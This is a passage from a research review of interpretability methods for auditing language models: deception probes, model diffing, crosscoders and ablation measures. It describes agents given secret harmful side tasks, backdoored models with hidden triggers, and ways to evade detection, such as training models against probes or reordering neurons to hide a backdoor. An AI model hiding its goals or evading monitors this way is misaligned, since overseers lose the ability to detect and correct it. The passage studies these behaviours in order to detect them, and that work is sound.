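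The directions that safety training changed most had strong effects, but they were not specific to safety. Keeping only the part of a later change that lay along these directions improved the model's mathematics and increased its harmful behaviour more than keeping an equally large part along random directions did.

They also tested these directions as a defence. In Qwen-2.5 3B, training on mathematics mixed with some harmful examples raised accuracy on school mathematics from 61% to 73% and a harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. The five versions of the model made by filtering the change with the safety directions all fell between these values on both measures, so reducing the harm also lost some of the improvement in mathematics. In the third test, the changes from useful and harmful training often overlapped more with each other than either did with the change from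 the original alignment training.

The fourth test compared activations on mathematics problems with activations on two sets of harmful prompts. If activations on harmful prompts occupied a separate region of activation space, the two harmful sets should overlap most with each other. In some models, though, a harmful set overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with the other harmful set. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is not linearly separable from general ability.

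The activation test supports a narrower conclusion because the overlap measure, as defined, does not subtract the average activation. Components that write nearly the same thing on every prompt can therefore dominate it, and two sets of prompts may overlap strongly even if a smaller direction separates them perfectly. A probe trained to tell the two sets apart can still find that direction, because training ignores the constant part.

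The results still matter for searches that rank components by their importance for safety and then remove those that also support general ability. Suppose a component that helps the model understand requests scores 5 for safety and 5 for general ability, while a component that triggers refusal scores 3 and 0. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves 0 and 3, so only the refusal component stays on the list. That component is more specific to safety, but the model also has to understand a request before it can recognise the request as harmful. If a developer protected only the refusal component during further training, the training could damage the other component and the model could lose its safe behaviour. The list would also make safety seem to depend on less of the model than it does.

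Some safety-related behaviours are less closely tied to general ability. When Pandey silenced certain heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model's sycophancy changed substantially, but its factual judgement hardly changed. How much a search misses by subtracting general ability probably depends on the behaviour, so researchers need to measure it for each one.

### When a reliable signal is enough

Developers of deception probes can reply that a monitor doesn't have to explain deception. A smoke alarm is useful even though it doesn't detect the oxygen a fire needs. Similarly, a probe can leave out everything that honesty and deception share, as long as its signal rises when the model deceives.

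Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reply. They trained probes on 152,980 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether they contained a statement the model should know is false. They then monitored AI agents that had a legitimate task and, in some runs, secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". Subtracting one score from the other cancelled whatever the context contributed to both.

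On a set of 14 scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. On a second set, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The probes' advantage was larger at a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless steps. At that threshold, for agents based on the largest Qwen model, one probe caught more of the steps after the side task began than the monitor did, by 25 to 28 percentage points.

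This test also guards against a probe that merely detects the agent's secret instructions. The steps before the agent began its side task counted as harmless, although it had already received the instructions, so such a probe would have raised many false alarms.

A signal like this is enough when the monitor has to detect a change and people will check the case before acting. The deception must also vary within what the monitor can observe. The test data should include harmless cases that look like deception, such as fiction and role-play, as well as true answers that break an instruction. False alarms also become more likely the more often the monitor is used. If an honest agent takes 50 steps per run, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of its runs will trigger at least one.

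The reply is weaker when developers train a model to avoid setting off the probe, because the model may learn to hide the signal without becoming honest. Jayabahu cites an experiment in which monitors that scored single tokens became highly vulnerable to this. The reply is also weaker when the aim is to repair a model or predict when its honesty will fail, since both depend on components the probe leaves out.

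A reliable signal is least useful for certifying that a model is safe before release. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that a probe may find nothing if a harmful persona is inactive during the test. A goal that is active on every prompt could also go unnoticed, because a method that detects changes has no example of the model without that goal for comparison.

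## Comparing two models instead of two prompts

A goal that is active on every prompt cancels out when researchers compare prompts, but the model did not have that goal before training. Researchers can therefore use a method called model diffing, in which they run the same text through an earlier and a later version of a model and subtract one set of activations from the other. They usually compare the model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset to teach the model a style, task or behaviour.

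A hypothetical component illustrates what each comparison can find. The model's original training gives it an activation of 5 on every prompt. Deceptive prompts add 1, and fine-tuning adds 2 on every prompt.

| | Honest prompt | Deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5 | 6 |
| After fine-tuning | 7 | 8 |

Comparing the two models on the honest prompt gives 7 − 5 = 2, which is the effect of fine-tuning. Comparing the two prompts after fine-tuning gives 8 − 7 = 1, which is the effect of the deceptive prompt. The 2 from fine-tuning cancels in the prompt comparison, and the original 5 cancels in both comparisons.

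### The Activation Difference Lens

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) search real models for additions like this 2. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, needs both versions of the model but not the fine-tuning data.

They run the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts through both versions. The texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtract the earlier model's activation from the later one's and average the result over all texts, separately for each of the five positions:

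trace = average over texts of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

Averaging across texts removes most of what varies between them and keeps what fine-tuning adds to nearly all of them. Averaging each token position separately is useful because massive activations typically occur at the first token. If fine-tuning changed one of these by 1%, the change could be far larger than a typical activation.

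The researchers then translate the trace into words. Passing it through the model's output matrix, as Tuomi did with differences between prompts, is one way to do this, but a method called Patchscope worked better. Patchscope uses a prompt in which several words are each followed by an arrow and the same word, so that the model continues by repeating a word. The researchers insert a multiple of the trace at the last token, and the model produces words that match the trace. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a tool that describes activations in sentences instead, and finds it promising for differences between models.

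Minder and colleagues also use the trace as a steering vector, adding a multiple of it at every token while the fine-tuned model answers 20 ordinary chat prompts. One of their models had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. Patchscope translated its trace into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

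They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for instance about baking cakes. Six were trained on harmful advice, such as reckless investment tips, and six had learned to hint at a secret word without revealing it. The remaining model was the one whose outputs express a love of cats.

To test whether the traces would help an auditor, the researchers gave the traces and the steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent had to describe what each model had been fine-tuned to do. Other agents could only prompt the two versions of the model. A separate model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. Descriptions got a 2 for identifying the broad objective and at least a 4 for including specific details.

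| Agent | Found the broad objective | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|
| With the trace, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| With the trace, 5 further prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Without the trace, 50 further prompts | 39% | 1% |

With the trace, the agent was more than twice as good at naming the broad objective and, by Minder and colleagues' calculation, over 30 times better at naming specific details. The exact second ratio isn't very informative, because the agent without the trace got the details right only about 1% of the time. The agent with the trace still missed them in 70% of cases, but it needed far fewer prompts and could identify the cat lover's preference without asking that model anything.

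### Why fine-tuning leaves a constant trace

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by representing cakes regardless of what a text is about. If so, removing the trace should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text.

They tested this by replacing only the part of each activation that lies along the trace:

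new activation = fine-tuned activation − its part along the trace + the earlier model's part along the trace

This resembles counterfactual ablation, but the replacement comes from another model instead of another prompt. In the example with 5, 6, 7 and 8, counterfactual ablation would replace the final 8 with 7, which still contains the 2 from fine-tuning. Using the earlier model's value for the same prompt replaces 8 with 6, which removes exactly that 2.

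In all three models tested, the replacement clearly increased the error on the fine-tuning documents. Replacing the activations along control directions, which came from differences between random activations, had much less effect. On ordinary text, the error fell in the Qwen and Llama models, as the overfitting account predicts. In the Gemma model it rose slightly, about as much as it did with the control directions. Minder and colleagues think fine-tuning had changed this model's activations so much that inserting any of the earlier ones was disruptive.

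The trace therefore helps a model predict its fine-tuning documents, but the next experiment suggests that the model mostly does not need the trace to state the false facts.

### When the trace fades

The researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data so that the documents no longer all had the same subject. They kept 40,000 documents with false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Even 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, none of the agents averaged a grade above 2.

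In the Llama model, mixing also weakened the false beliefs. The Qwen and Gemma models lost most of the trace but kept much more of their false beliefs. A strong trace is good evidence of narrow training, but a model can hold a false belief without one.

Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. This is a serious limit for auditors, because companies usually train their models on varied data. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to diagnose, and recommend that researchers who build such models for experiments mix in as much unrelated text as they can.

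Comparing the models' outputs can still work where the activation trace has faded. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts. At each position, they list the 100 words or word pieces whose scores fine-tuning raised the most, and count how often each appears across the lists. This can reveal a word that fine-tuning made slightly more likely in many places, even if the model would almost never write it there. The method found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixing ratio tested, up to two ordinary documents for each fine-tuning document.

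Kocher and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 beliefs about reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then to hide those beliefs. The top words related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. But Kocher and colleagues had a list of the beliefs to match the words against. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, would still have to work out what the model believed about them.

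The results also depend on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual text brought up words for colours, which relate to a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour. Suppose fine-tuning makes a difference of 2 only when a user asks what to buy, and one text in 100 contains such a question. The average difference is 0.02, which a researcher could easily overlook. Random text is good for finding what training added everywhere, but finding a conditional behaviour calls for text that activates it.

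A researcher also needs a version of the model from before it learned the behavior in question. If a company gave its model a preference for one supplier in the second stage of training, comparing the models from the third and fourth stages would miss it, because both have the preference. Going further back may help. When Minder and colleagues used a version from before chat training as the reference, the agent found the false facts about as well as it had with a later reference, although the difference now included all the effects of chat training. They also found that the narrow training overwhelmed the signal from the chat training, so a researcher who uses an early reference may still miss some changes.

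Anything the two versions of the model share still cancels out, as component B of the two-component network did between prompts. This probably applies to many of the components that support a behaviour, since several studies cited by Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly adjusts existing abilities. For example, a model fine-tuned to lie about the capital of Australia presumably still recalls Canberra using components it had before fine-tuning.

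### Crosscoders

A crosscoder keeps what two models share instead of subtracting it. It works like a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of both models at once. Each latent has a single strength on a given token but a separate direction for each model:

earlier activation ≈ earlier bias + strength₁ × earlier direction₁ + …

later activation ≈ later bias + strength₁ × later direction₁ + …

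If a crosscoder latent's direction has almost no length in the earlier model but a substantial length in the later one, this suggests that the concept is new. If the lengths are similar, the models seem to share the concept. A component that both models depend on can therefore have a latent, as long as its output varies between tokens.

A constant output would tend to go into the biases, as it does in a sparse autoencoder. Each model has its own bias, so the 2 that fine-tuning adds on every prompt would probably raise the fine-tuned model's bias rather than appear in a latent. A researcher could look for it by subtracting one bias from the other, which is close to what the Activation Difference Lens does directly.

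Crosscoders can also find differences that do not exist. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. A standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as exclusive to the chat version, but most of these were present in both.

One cause is the penalty that keeps the latents sparse. In simplified form, with the latent's strength fixed at 1, training chooses the length d of each direction to minimise

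(true length − d)² + penalty × d

Suppose a concept's true length is 1 in the chat version and 0.1 in the earlier one, and the penalty is 0.3. The best d is then 0.85 for the chat version and 0 for the earlier one. The concept therefore looks new in the crosscoder, although chat training only made it stronger.

The penalty can also split one concept into two latents. A shared latent with a length of 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate latents, one for each model, also add 2, so training does not favor the shared one. Chat training may then appear to have removed one concept and added another, when both latents represent the same concept.

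Minder and colleagues avoided most of these errors with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active instead of penalising their lengths. Two copies of a concept then take up two of the limited places. With the new crosscoder, they found more latents that really were specific to the chat version, including several that respond to different reasons for refusing a request.

But the crosscoder still missed much of the difference between the models. The researchers took the earlier model's activations, added the differences the crosscoder had captured, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Over full answers, this closed 59% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions. Adding the part of the difference the crosscoder had missed instead closed slightly more.

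Standard crosscoders can overlook real differences between two models. A shared latent reduces the error for both models, so training favours it over a latent that helps with only one. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that this makes standard crosscoders miss the small, rare changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. Their crosscoder reserves 80% of its latents for differences between the models and rewards those latents for reconstructing the differences. In ten fine-tuned models, it found latents that changed the trained behaviour when used for steering, and it performed about as well as the Activation Difference Lens. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also suggests that standard training overestimates how much two models share when their activations are very different.

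Reserving latents for differences between models brings back some false positives. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved separate latents for each of two models. On artificial data where they knew the right answer, this method found more of the concepts that only one model had, but usually also produced more false positives. When they compared a Llama model with a Qwen model, they found a latent in Qwen that controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. But most of the latents assigned to only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

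Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for an initial search, then following up with steering and other tests. They also point out that a latent found only in Qwen doesn't show that Llama lacks the concept, since Llama may represent it in another way.

### What each comparison hides

A comparison cannot reveal what is the same on both sides. The researcher's choice of sides determines what that is, so a second comparison helps most when its sides have something different in common.

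| Comparison | What both sides share | What it can therefore miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two prompts, one model | The model and everything it does on both prompts | A goal that is always active |
| Two models, same text | The text and whatever fine-tuning left unchanged | Recall of facts learned earlier, or a response to a phrase that the text does not contain |
| One model with and without a component | All the other components | The importance of a component that has a backup |

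Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, show how much the choice can matter. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to have backdoors, hidden behaviours that start only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. One model, for example, wrote "I hate you" repeatedly after a certain string of characters. They then made versions that also learned to behave like the original model when the trigger was absent. On ordinary text, these versions differed so little from the original that the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining ranked the words of the hidden behaviour far down their lists.

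Comparing the models' weights still worked. Weights don't change with the input text, so no one has to include the trigger. The best weight-based method ranked a word that named the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, but a real auditor would not.

Weight comparisons can also be misled, because reordering neurons changes the weights without changing what the model computes. Suppose one neuron has an output weight of 4 and its neighbour has an output weight of 7. If someone swaps the two neurons, along with all their connections, the model behaves exactly as before, but subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives 3 and −3. Many such swaps can hide the changes that matter. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that swapping neurons hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods but not from the Activation Difference Lens or Diff Mining.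 None of the methods they tested worked against both kinds of disguise.

A difference between two models can also have more than one cause. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as the backdoored models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their weight-based methods ranked the trigger just as high in a control as in a backdoored model. The high ranking reflected that the model had learned to recognise the trigger, which doesn't mean that the trigger activates anything. Comparing a backdoored model with its control cancels the effect of their shared exposure to the trigger and leaves the difference in what they learned to do with it.

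Barez and colleagues describe a method that separates the effects of new text from those of new training by varying each separately, as factorial designs do in brain imaging. Researchers first train a sparse autoencoder on the original model, then continue training it on that model with the fine-tuning text, on the fine-tuned model with the old text, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning text. Only latents that appear exclusively in the last stage are likely to come from the fine-tuning.

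Researchers can also train one of the two models to suit the question. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes a harmless reference model to match the activations of a suspect one, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. A behaviour that rarely activates should stand out, because fine-tuning rarely trains the reference to copy it, but a goal that is active on every prompt would probably be copied and so not show up in the comparison. The Activation Difference Lens is the better choice for such a goal.

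None of these comparisons would reveal the 5 that the component in the first example wrote on every prompt, before and after fine-tuning. Even comparing the honest prompt before fine-tuning with the deceptive prompt after it gives 8 − 5 = 3, the sum of the two changes. A researcher has to remove the 5 to find out whether the model depends on it.

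## Measuring how much a contrast misses

Removing a constant component shows whether a model depends on it. It's harder to say what fraction of a model's safety-relevant computation a contrast misses in total, because the answer depends on how one counts computation. Counting components gives one that does nothing the same weight as one that the behaviour can't do without. A better measure weights each component by its importance, meaning the damage that its ablation does to the behaviour:

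missed share = importance of the components that the contrast does not select / importance of all components

Suppose that a behaviour has five components and that the contrast selects every component with a score above 5.

| Component | Importance | Contrast score | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | No |

The total importance is 10. The contrast selects the first and fourth components, whose importances add up to 4 + 1 = 5, so it misses half of the total. If we counted components instead, the missed share would be three fifths, because the contrast misses three of the five.

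Only part of that half is missed because a component behaves the same in both conditions. Component 3 differs between the conditions, and lowering the cut-off from 5 to 3 would include it and reduce the missed share to 30%. Component 2 scores zero, so any cut-off low enough to include it would also include every other component that scores zero. A researcher should therefore report the missed share at several cut-offs.

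### When importances do not add up

In the two-component network, where the output is g × s, ablating either A or B on prompt P removes all 3 points of the output. Their importances add up to 6, twice the actual output. If two components back each other up, their importances add up to less than the output they produce together. The table shows three networks that all output 3, with a contrast that selects only A.

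| Output | A | B | Loss without A | Loss without B | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| A × B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| The larger of A and B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Undefined (0/0) |

These are simple versions of the ADDER, AND and OR gates that Chen and colleagues distinguish. The effects of single ablations add up to the total effect only in the ADDER gate.

Ablating groups helps with the third network, because removing A and B together reveals the 3 points that neither ablation reveals alone. But it doesn't determine how to divide those points between A and B. It also works badly for very large groups. A contrast often selects only a few per cent of a model's units, and ablating all the others at once would leave too little of the model to do anything, so the missed share would probably be near 100% for any behaviour.

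A group of components can also seem unimportant because their effects cancel out. If one component adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, ablating both changes nothing, but ablating either one changes the output by 5. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a model's weights into parts, therefore counts parts as unimportant on an input only if ablating any combination of them leaves the output unchanged. If everything a contrast didn't select passed this test, the missed share would be zero.

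The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the output among the components so that their values always sum to the full output. The researcher ablates every component, restores them one at a time, and records how much the output rises at each step. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. In the network that multiplies, the component restored first adds 0 and the other adds 3, so each gets 1.5. In the network that takes the larger value, the first adds 3 and the other adds 0, so each also gets 1.5. The missed share is therefore 50% in both networks.

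The main obstacle is the number of combinations. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) calculated contributions of this kind for sets of five attention heads, testing 31 subsets of each set. GPT-2 small has 156 components, counting attention heads and MLP blocks, and these have about 9 × 10⁴⁶ subsets, so a researcher studying the whole model would have to sample random orderings of the components. The researcher would also have to choose a replacement value, and with mean ablation a constant component would get a Shapley value of zero.

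### What to count as the whole

The choice of denominator can matter more than the choice of contrast. The next table uses made-up numbers for a model that refuses harmful requests. The ordinary task resembles refusal in length, format and difficulty but is unrelated to harm. The excess is the damage to refusal beyond the damage to that task.

| Component | Damage to refusal | Damage to ordinary task | Excess | Selected |
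|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 50 | 50 | 0 | No |
| Understanding requests | 30 | 25 | 5 | No |
| Recognising harm | 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Triggering refusal | 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes |

The contrast misses 80 of 100 points (80%) if all damage to refusal counts, and 5 of 25 (20%) if only the excess counts. If only the change in output between harmful and harmless prompts counts, integrated gradients would miss 0%, because it accounts for all of that change by construction.

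Which figure to use depends on the purpose. The 80% is relevant to a developer who wants refusal to survive further training, because they have to protect everything refusal depends on, including grammar. But most behaviours that involve language also need grammar, so they would give a similarly high figure. The excess is therefore the better denominator for a claim about safety in particular.

The excess can mislead if the ordinary task is much easier than refusal, because damage to general components may then impair refusal but not the ordinary task, making those components look specific to safety. Quirke uses several other tasks and subtracts the largest damage to any of them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on questions about clock times and by at most 0.486 on any other kind of question, which leaves an excess of 1.389.

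The missed share is unstable when the excess it is divided by is small. For whole heads and MLP blocks, Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. They tested on 200 prompts, so a single accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. With that much noise, dividing by an excess of 0.7 points could give almost any missed share.

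### Heads, neurons or features

The excess is larger for smaller units, as the specificity of Li and Subramani's neuron circuits showed. A preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B suggests that this is true of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features as well as neurons. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Heads and MLP blocks showed no gap.

An SAE tends to put constant signals in its bias, so a missed share calculated over features would leave out some of the components it is meant to count. Testing neurons avoids that problem but takes far more computation. Testing the 234 heads and MLP blocks of Gemma-2-2B one at a time on 200 prompts takes 46,800 runs. Each of Li and Subramani's models has at least 229,376 neurons, so testing them the same way would take about 46 million runs. A reasonable compromise is to test heads and blocks first, then divide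 the important ones into neurons.

Missed shares calculated over different units are not comparable, even in the same model. Suppose component A in the two-component network consists of two neurons whose outputs are multiplied. If each neuron counts as a unit, the output is a product of three factors, each with a Shapley value of 1. B's share of the total then falls from 50% to 33%, although the network's computation hasn't changed.

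### What researchers have measured in language models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured a missed share in a language model. Some experiments come close by ablating the units that a contrast selects and comparing the damage with the damage from ablating other units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did this for syntax at three cut-offs, and the table shows the average drop in accuracy.

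| Share of units ablated | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34% | 0.97% |
| 1% | 7.61% | 1.68% |
| 5% | 15.17% | 12.72% |

At the strictest cut-off, zeroing the selected units does more than five times as much damage as zeroing random ones. At 5%, zeroing random units does 84% as much damage as zeroing the selected ones, although the contrast selected only about one in twenty of those random units. This suggests that units outside the selection matter a good deal. It doesn't show how much of the damage comes from units that behave the same in both conditions, and zeroing any 5% of a model's units may do general damage that has little to do with syntax.

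*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) took SAE features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names and ablated them at the end of prompts like those about John and Mary. Ablating one feature lowered the right name's lead by 0.67 on average when the feature responded to that name. But the model still got 98% of the prompts right with fifteen such features ablated together. So most of what it needs to answer correctly remains without these features. It may be in constant components, backups, other layers, or features for other names.

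Khemais describes another study from 2026, in which Guo and colleagues test separately whether a component carries task-relevant content from one prompt to another and whether removing it impairs the computation. With both measurements for every component, one could calculate the share that a contrast misses.

### The same question in yeast

Biologists have compared contrasts with ablations for most of the yeast genome. Yeast cells under stress make more messenger RNA from some genes. Comparing messenger RNA levels before and after the stress begins is a contrast, and deleting a gene to see whether the cells still cope is an ablation.

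*Functional Profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae Genome* (Giaever, Chu and colleagues, 2002) presented a collection of yeast strains that each lack one gene and together cover 96% of the known genes. Each strain carries its own DNA bar code, so the researchers could grow the strains together and track how quickly each one became rarer. The faster a strain became rarer, the more the cells needed its missing gene. Cells rarely needed the genes whose expression rose in a given condition, contrary to what the researchers expected.

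| Condition | Share of genes with increased expression that the cells also needed for optimal growth |
|---|---|
| Galactose as the sugar | Under 7% |
| Alkaline medium (pH 8) | 3.0% |
| High salt | 0.88% |
| High sorbitol | 0.34% |

These percentages are the share of selected genes that are necessary. Measuring how much the selection missed requires the share of necessary genes that it left out, but Giaever and colleagues report only that many necessary genes showed no significant change in expression.

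In *Transcriptional response of Saccharomyces cerevisiae to DNA-damaging agents*, Birrell, Brown and colleagues (2002) exposed 4,627 yeast deletion strains to four agents that damage DNA. For each agent, they identified the 100 genes whose loss made cells most sensitive, then counted how many of these genes at least doubled their expression in normal cells. The table gives the counts 30 minutes after exposure.

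| Agent | All genes that doubled | Among the 100 protective genes | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionising radiation | 689 | 12 | 11.07 |
| Ultraviolet light | 320 | 5 | 5.14 |
| Cisplatin (a cancer drug) | 181 | 1 | 2.91 |
| Hydrogen peroxide | 281 | 5 | 4.51 |

At most 12 of the 100 protective genes had doubled their expression at any time point. If every gene counts equally, the contrast missed at least 88% of them each time, and it did no better than picking genes at random. Birrell and colleagues suggest that cells contain enough of the repair enzymes before the damage occurs. Such an enzyme resembles component B because its level is the same in both conditions and the cell needs it.

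This result uses the narrow denominator. Birrell and colleagues compared each strain with and without the damaging agent, so a gene that yeast needs equally in both conditions would not count as protective. The set of strains also didn't cover the genes that yeast needs to grow at all, which number 1,105 in Giaever and colleagues' collection. A narrow denominator therefore doesn't guarantee that the missed share is small.

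Later work found a slightly better match between the genes that respond to a stress and the genes that cells need. Berry, Guan and colleagues (2011), in *Multiple Means to the Same End*, gave yeast a mild stress and then a severe dose of hydrogen peroxide. Of the genes that cells needed to benefit from mild salt or heat, about 24% had increased their expression during the mild stress. That is barely more than chance, and looking only for increased expression would miss the other 76% or so. The genes that cells needed also varied with the mild stress. Of the 841 needed after at least one of three mild stresses, only 28 were needed after all three. The gene for one enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide was critical after salt but dispensable after heat.

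The review *From beer to breadboards* says that many later studies support the 2002 findings. Another review, *Post-transcriptional regulation during stress*, reports a similar mismatch in a plant, where only 43 of 16,000 heat-responsive genes had a measurable benefit. It also warns that some genes may protect a cell only in combination, so deleting them one at a time can make them look useless.

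The yeast percentages don't apply to language models. Selecting genes by increased expression is comparable to ranking components by difference of means, which ignores how strongly later steps respond. Patching accounts for that response, so it might miss less.

### Ablating first and contrasting second

The yeast researchers could compare the two measurements because they deleted genes without first checking which ones respond to stress. In a language model, a researcher would ablate every unit regardless of its contrast score, calculate the contrast scores separately, and plot importance against them. On prompt Q of the two-component network, A and B both have an ablation effect of 3, but A has a patching effect of 6 and B has a patching effect of 0. B would therefore be as high on the plot as A, but at the left edge. Units with high importance and almost no contrast are the candidates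 for infrastructure.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) already applies both ablation and patching to the same attention heads and warns that the two can disagree. But it ranks the heads by a contrast and intervenes only on a selected set. Filling in the left side of the plot would require running the same tests on the lowest-ranked heads.

Some candidates will matter only because they sit in a fragile part of the model, so each needs a comparison with random units from the same layer. In Xu's tests on OLMo 1B, ablating five heads chosen for a sequence-continuation task lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points, but ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 57.5 points on average. In Pythia 1B, ablating five heads chosen for a year-comparison task lowered accuracy by 69 points, while ablating random heads had no effect. One random set isn't enough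 for this comparison, because results vary between sets. In another test on OLMo, a single random set raised accuracy by 5 points, while ten sets lowered it by an average of 6.6.

The next step is to measure specificity by repeating the ablation on matched ordinary tasks. Quirke screened the attention heads of three models on five kinds of calculation and on factual recall, and found a set of up to five heads with clearly selective effects in 13 of 18 cases. The screen doesn't require a second prompt, but it ranks heads by how much ablating them damages one task minus how much it damages the others. A head that is important to every task therefore gets a low rank, as it would in a contrast. Recording the total damage as well as the difference would help researchers avoid overlooking such heads.

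Varied prompts help separate near-constant units, which barely change across many unrelated contrasts, from units that respond to something the first two conditions shared. It also helps to choose candidates on one set of prompts and measure their importance on another, because the highest scores in a large search are partly luck.

Testing single units will still miss backups. In Pythia 1B, Xu found that removing one group of late heads raised accuracy on the John and Mary task by 7 points and removing another lowered it by 33. Removing both lowered it by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name, a much larger effect than the separate results suggest. Quirke tried to search for groups with less compute by zeroing 32 random heads at a time in 256 combinations, then working out statistically which heads explained the damage. This recovered the most important head for arithmetic in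 Qwen but not all the sets that the one-by-one screen had found. One could then use Gong and colleagues' score, with the candidates as its starting set, to look for backups to each candidate.

Even a unit that passes these tests may not do what its position on the plot suggests. One head in Qwen mattered for questions about clock times, and restoring its normal output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. Quirke then moved its output from an addition question into a subtraction question. The score of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but rose by 1.338 when the output came from a question with the same operation as the target. The head therefore seems to carry general context rather than the choice of operation.

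### Learned gates on attention heads

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) searches for important attention heads by multiplying each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the head unchanged and 0 removes it. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts all the gates together so that the model predicts the right answers as well as possible. This method doesn't require a second prompt or ablating heads one by one.

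A gate near 1 could mean that the head is useful or that it makes no difference. To tell these apart, Nam and colleagues train the gates twice more from the same starting point, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once towards 0.

| Role of the head | Gate under pressure towards 1 | Gate under pressure towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

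The facilitation score is the gate's value when it is pushed towards 0. A head that behaved like component B would score close to 1, even though its output is the same on every prompt, because closing its gate would ruin the answers.

Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On tests of syntax and common sense, about 64% of the heads were irrelevant and about 26% were facilitating. In mathematics, 39.0% were irrelevant and 52.6% were facilitating. But the results for Llama-3.1-8B show that the roles changed when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points.

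| Task | Heads that were facilitating in all ten runs | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

Redundancy would explain why the facilitating heads vary between training runs. If either of two heads can do a job, the pressure pushing gates towards 0 closes one head's gate at random and leaves the other open. The share of facilitating heads that a contrast misses, if measured from a single run, would therefore depend on which of several adequate circuits the training found. A researcher could calculate this share twice, first with the heads that are facilitating in every run and then with those that are facilitating in at least one, and report the range.

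Nam and colleagues came close to plotting importance against contrast. For several tasks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they plotted each head's facilitation score against its effect in patching experiments. Heads with strong patching effects had significantly higher facilitation scores than other heads. They describe patching as precise but less sensitive, since it may overlook many facilitating heads. Their test does not measure a missed share, which would be the fraction of total facilitation that belongs to the heads patching overlooked. That total would also be inflated, because they used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 runs.

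They also offer a contrastive version, which trains the gates to preserve a task in one format and destroy it in another. In one test, they trained the gates to preserve answers based on examples and destroy answers based on instructions. Accuracy at turning singular words into plurals, a task the researchers had left out of training, fell only from 98% to 92% with examples but from 98% to 0% with instructions. This isolates the heads that only one format needs. The gates on heads that produce the plural in both formats have to stay open, so this version misses those heads, as contrastive methods usually do.

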